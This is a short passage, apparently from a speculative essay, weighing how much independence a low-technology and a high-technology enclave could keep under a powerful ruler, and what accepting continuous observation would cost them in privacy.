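The low-technology enclave could keep nearly all of this with no device inside its borders. The high-technology enclave could keep most of it, but its laboratories and computers would be only partly its own. If it also accepted continuous observation of its people, it would keep its laws, but its members would lose most of their privacy and might reasonably stop calling themselves exempt. With or without sensors, neither community could have the permanent separation Fehlinger asked about in 2001 while it remained within the ruler's reach.
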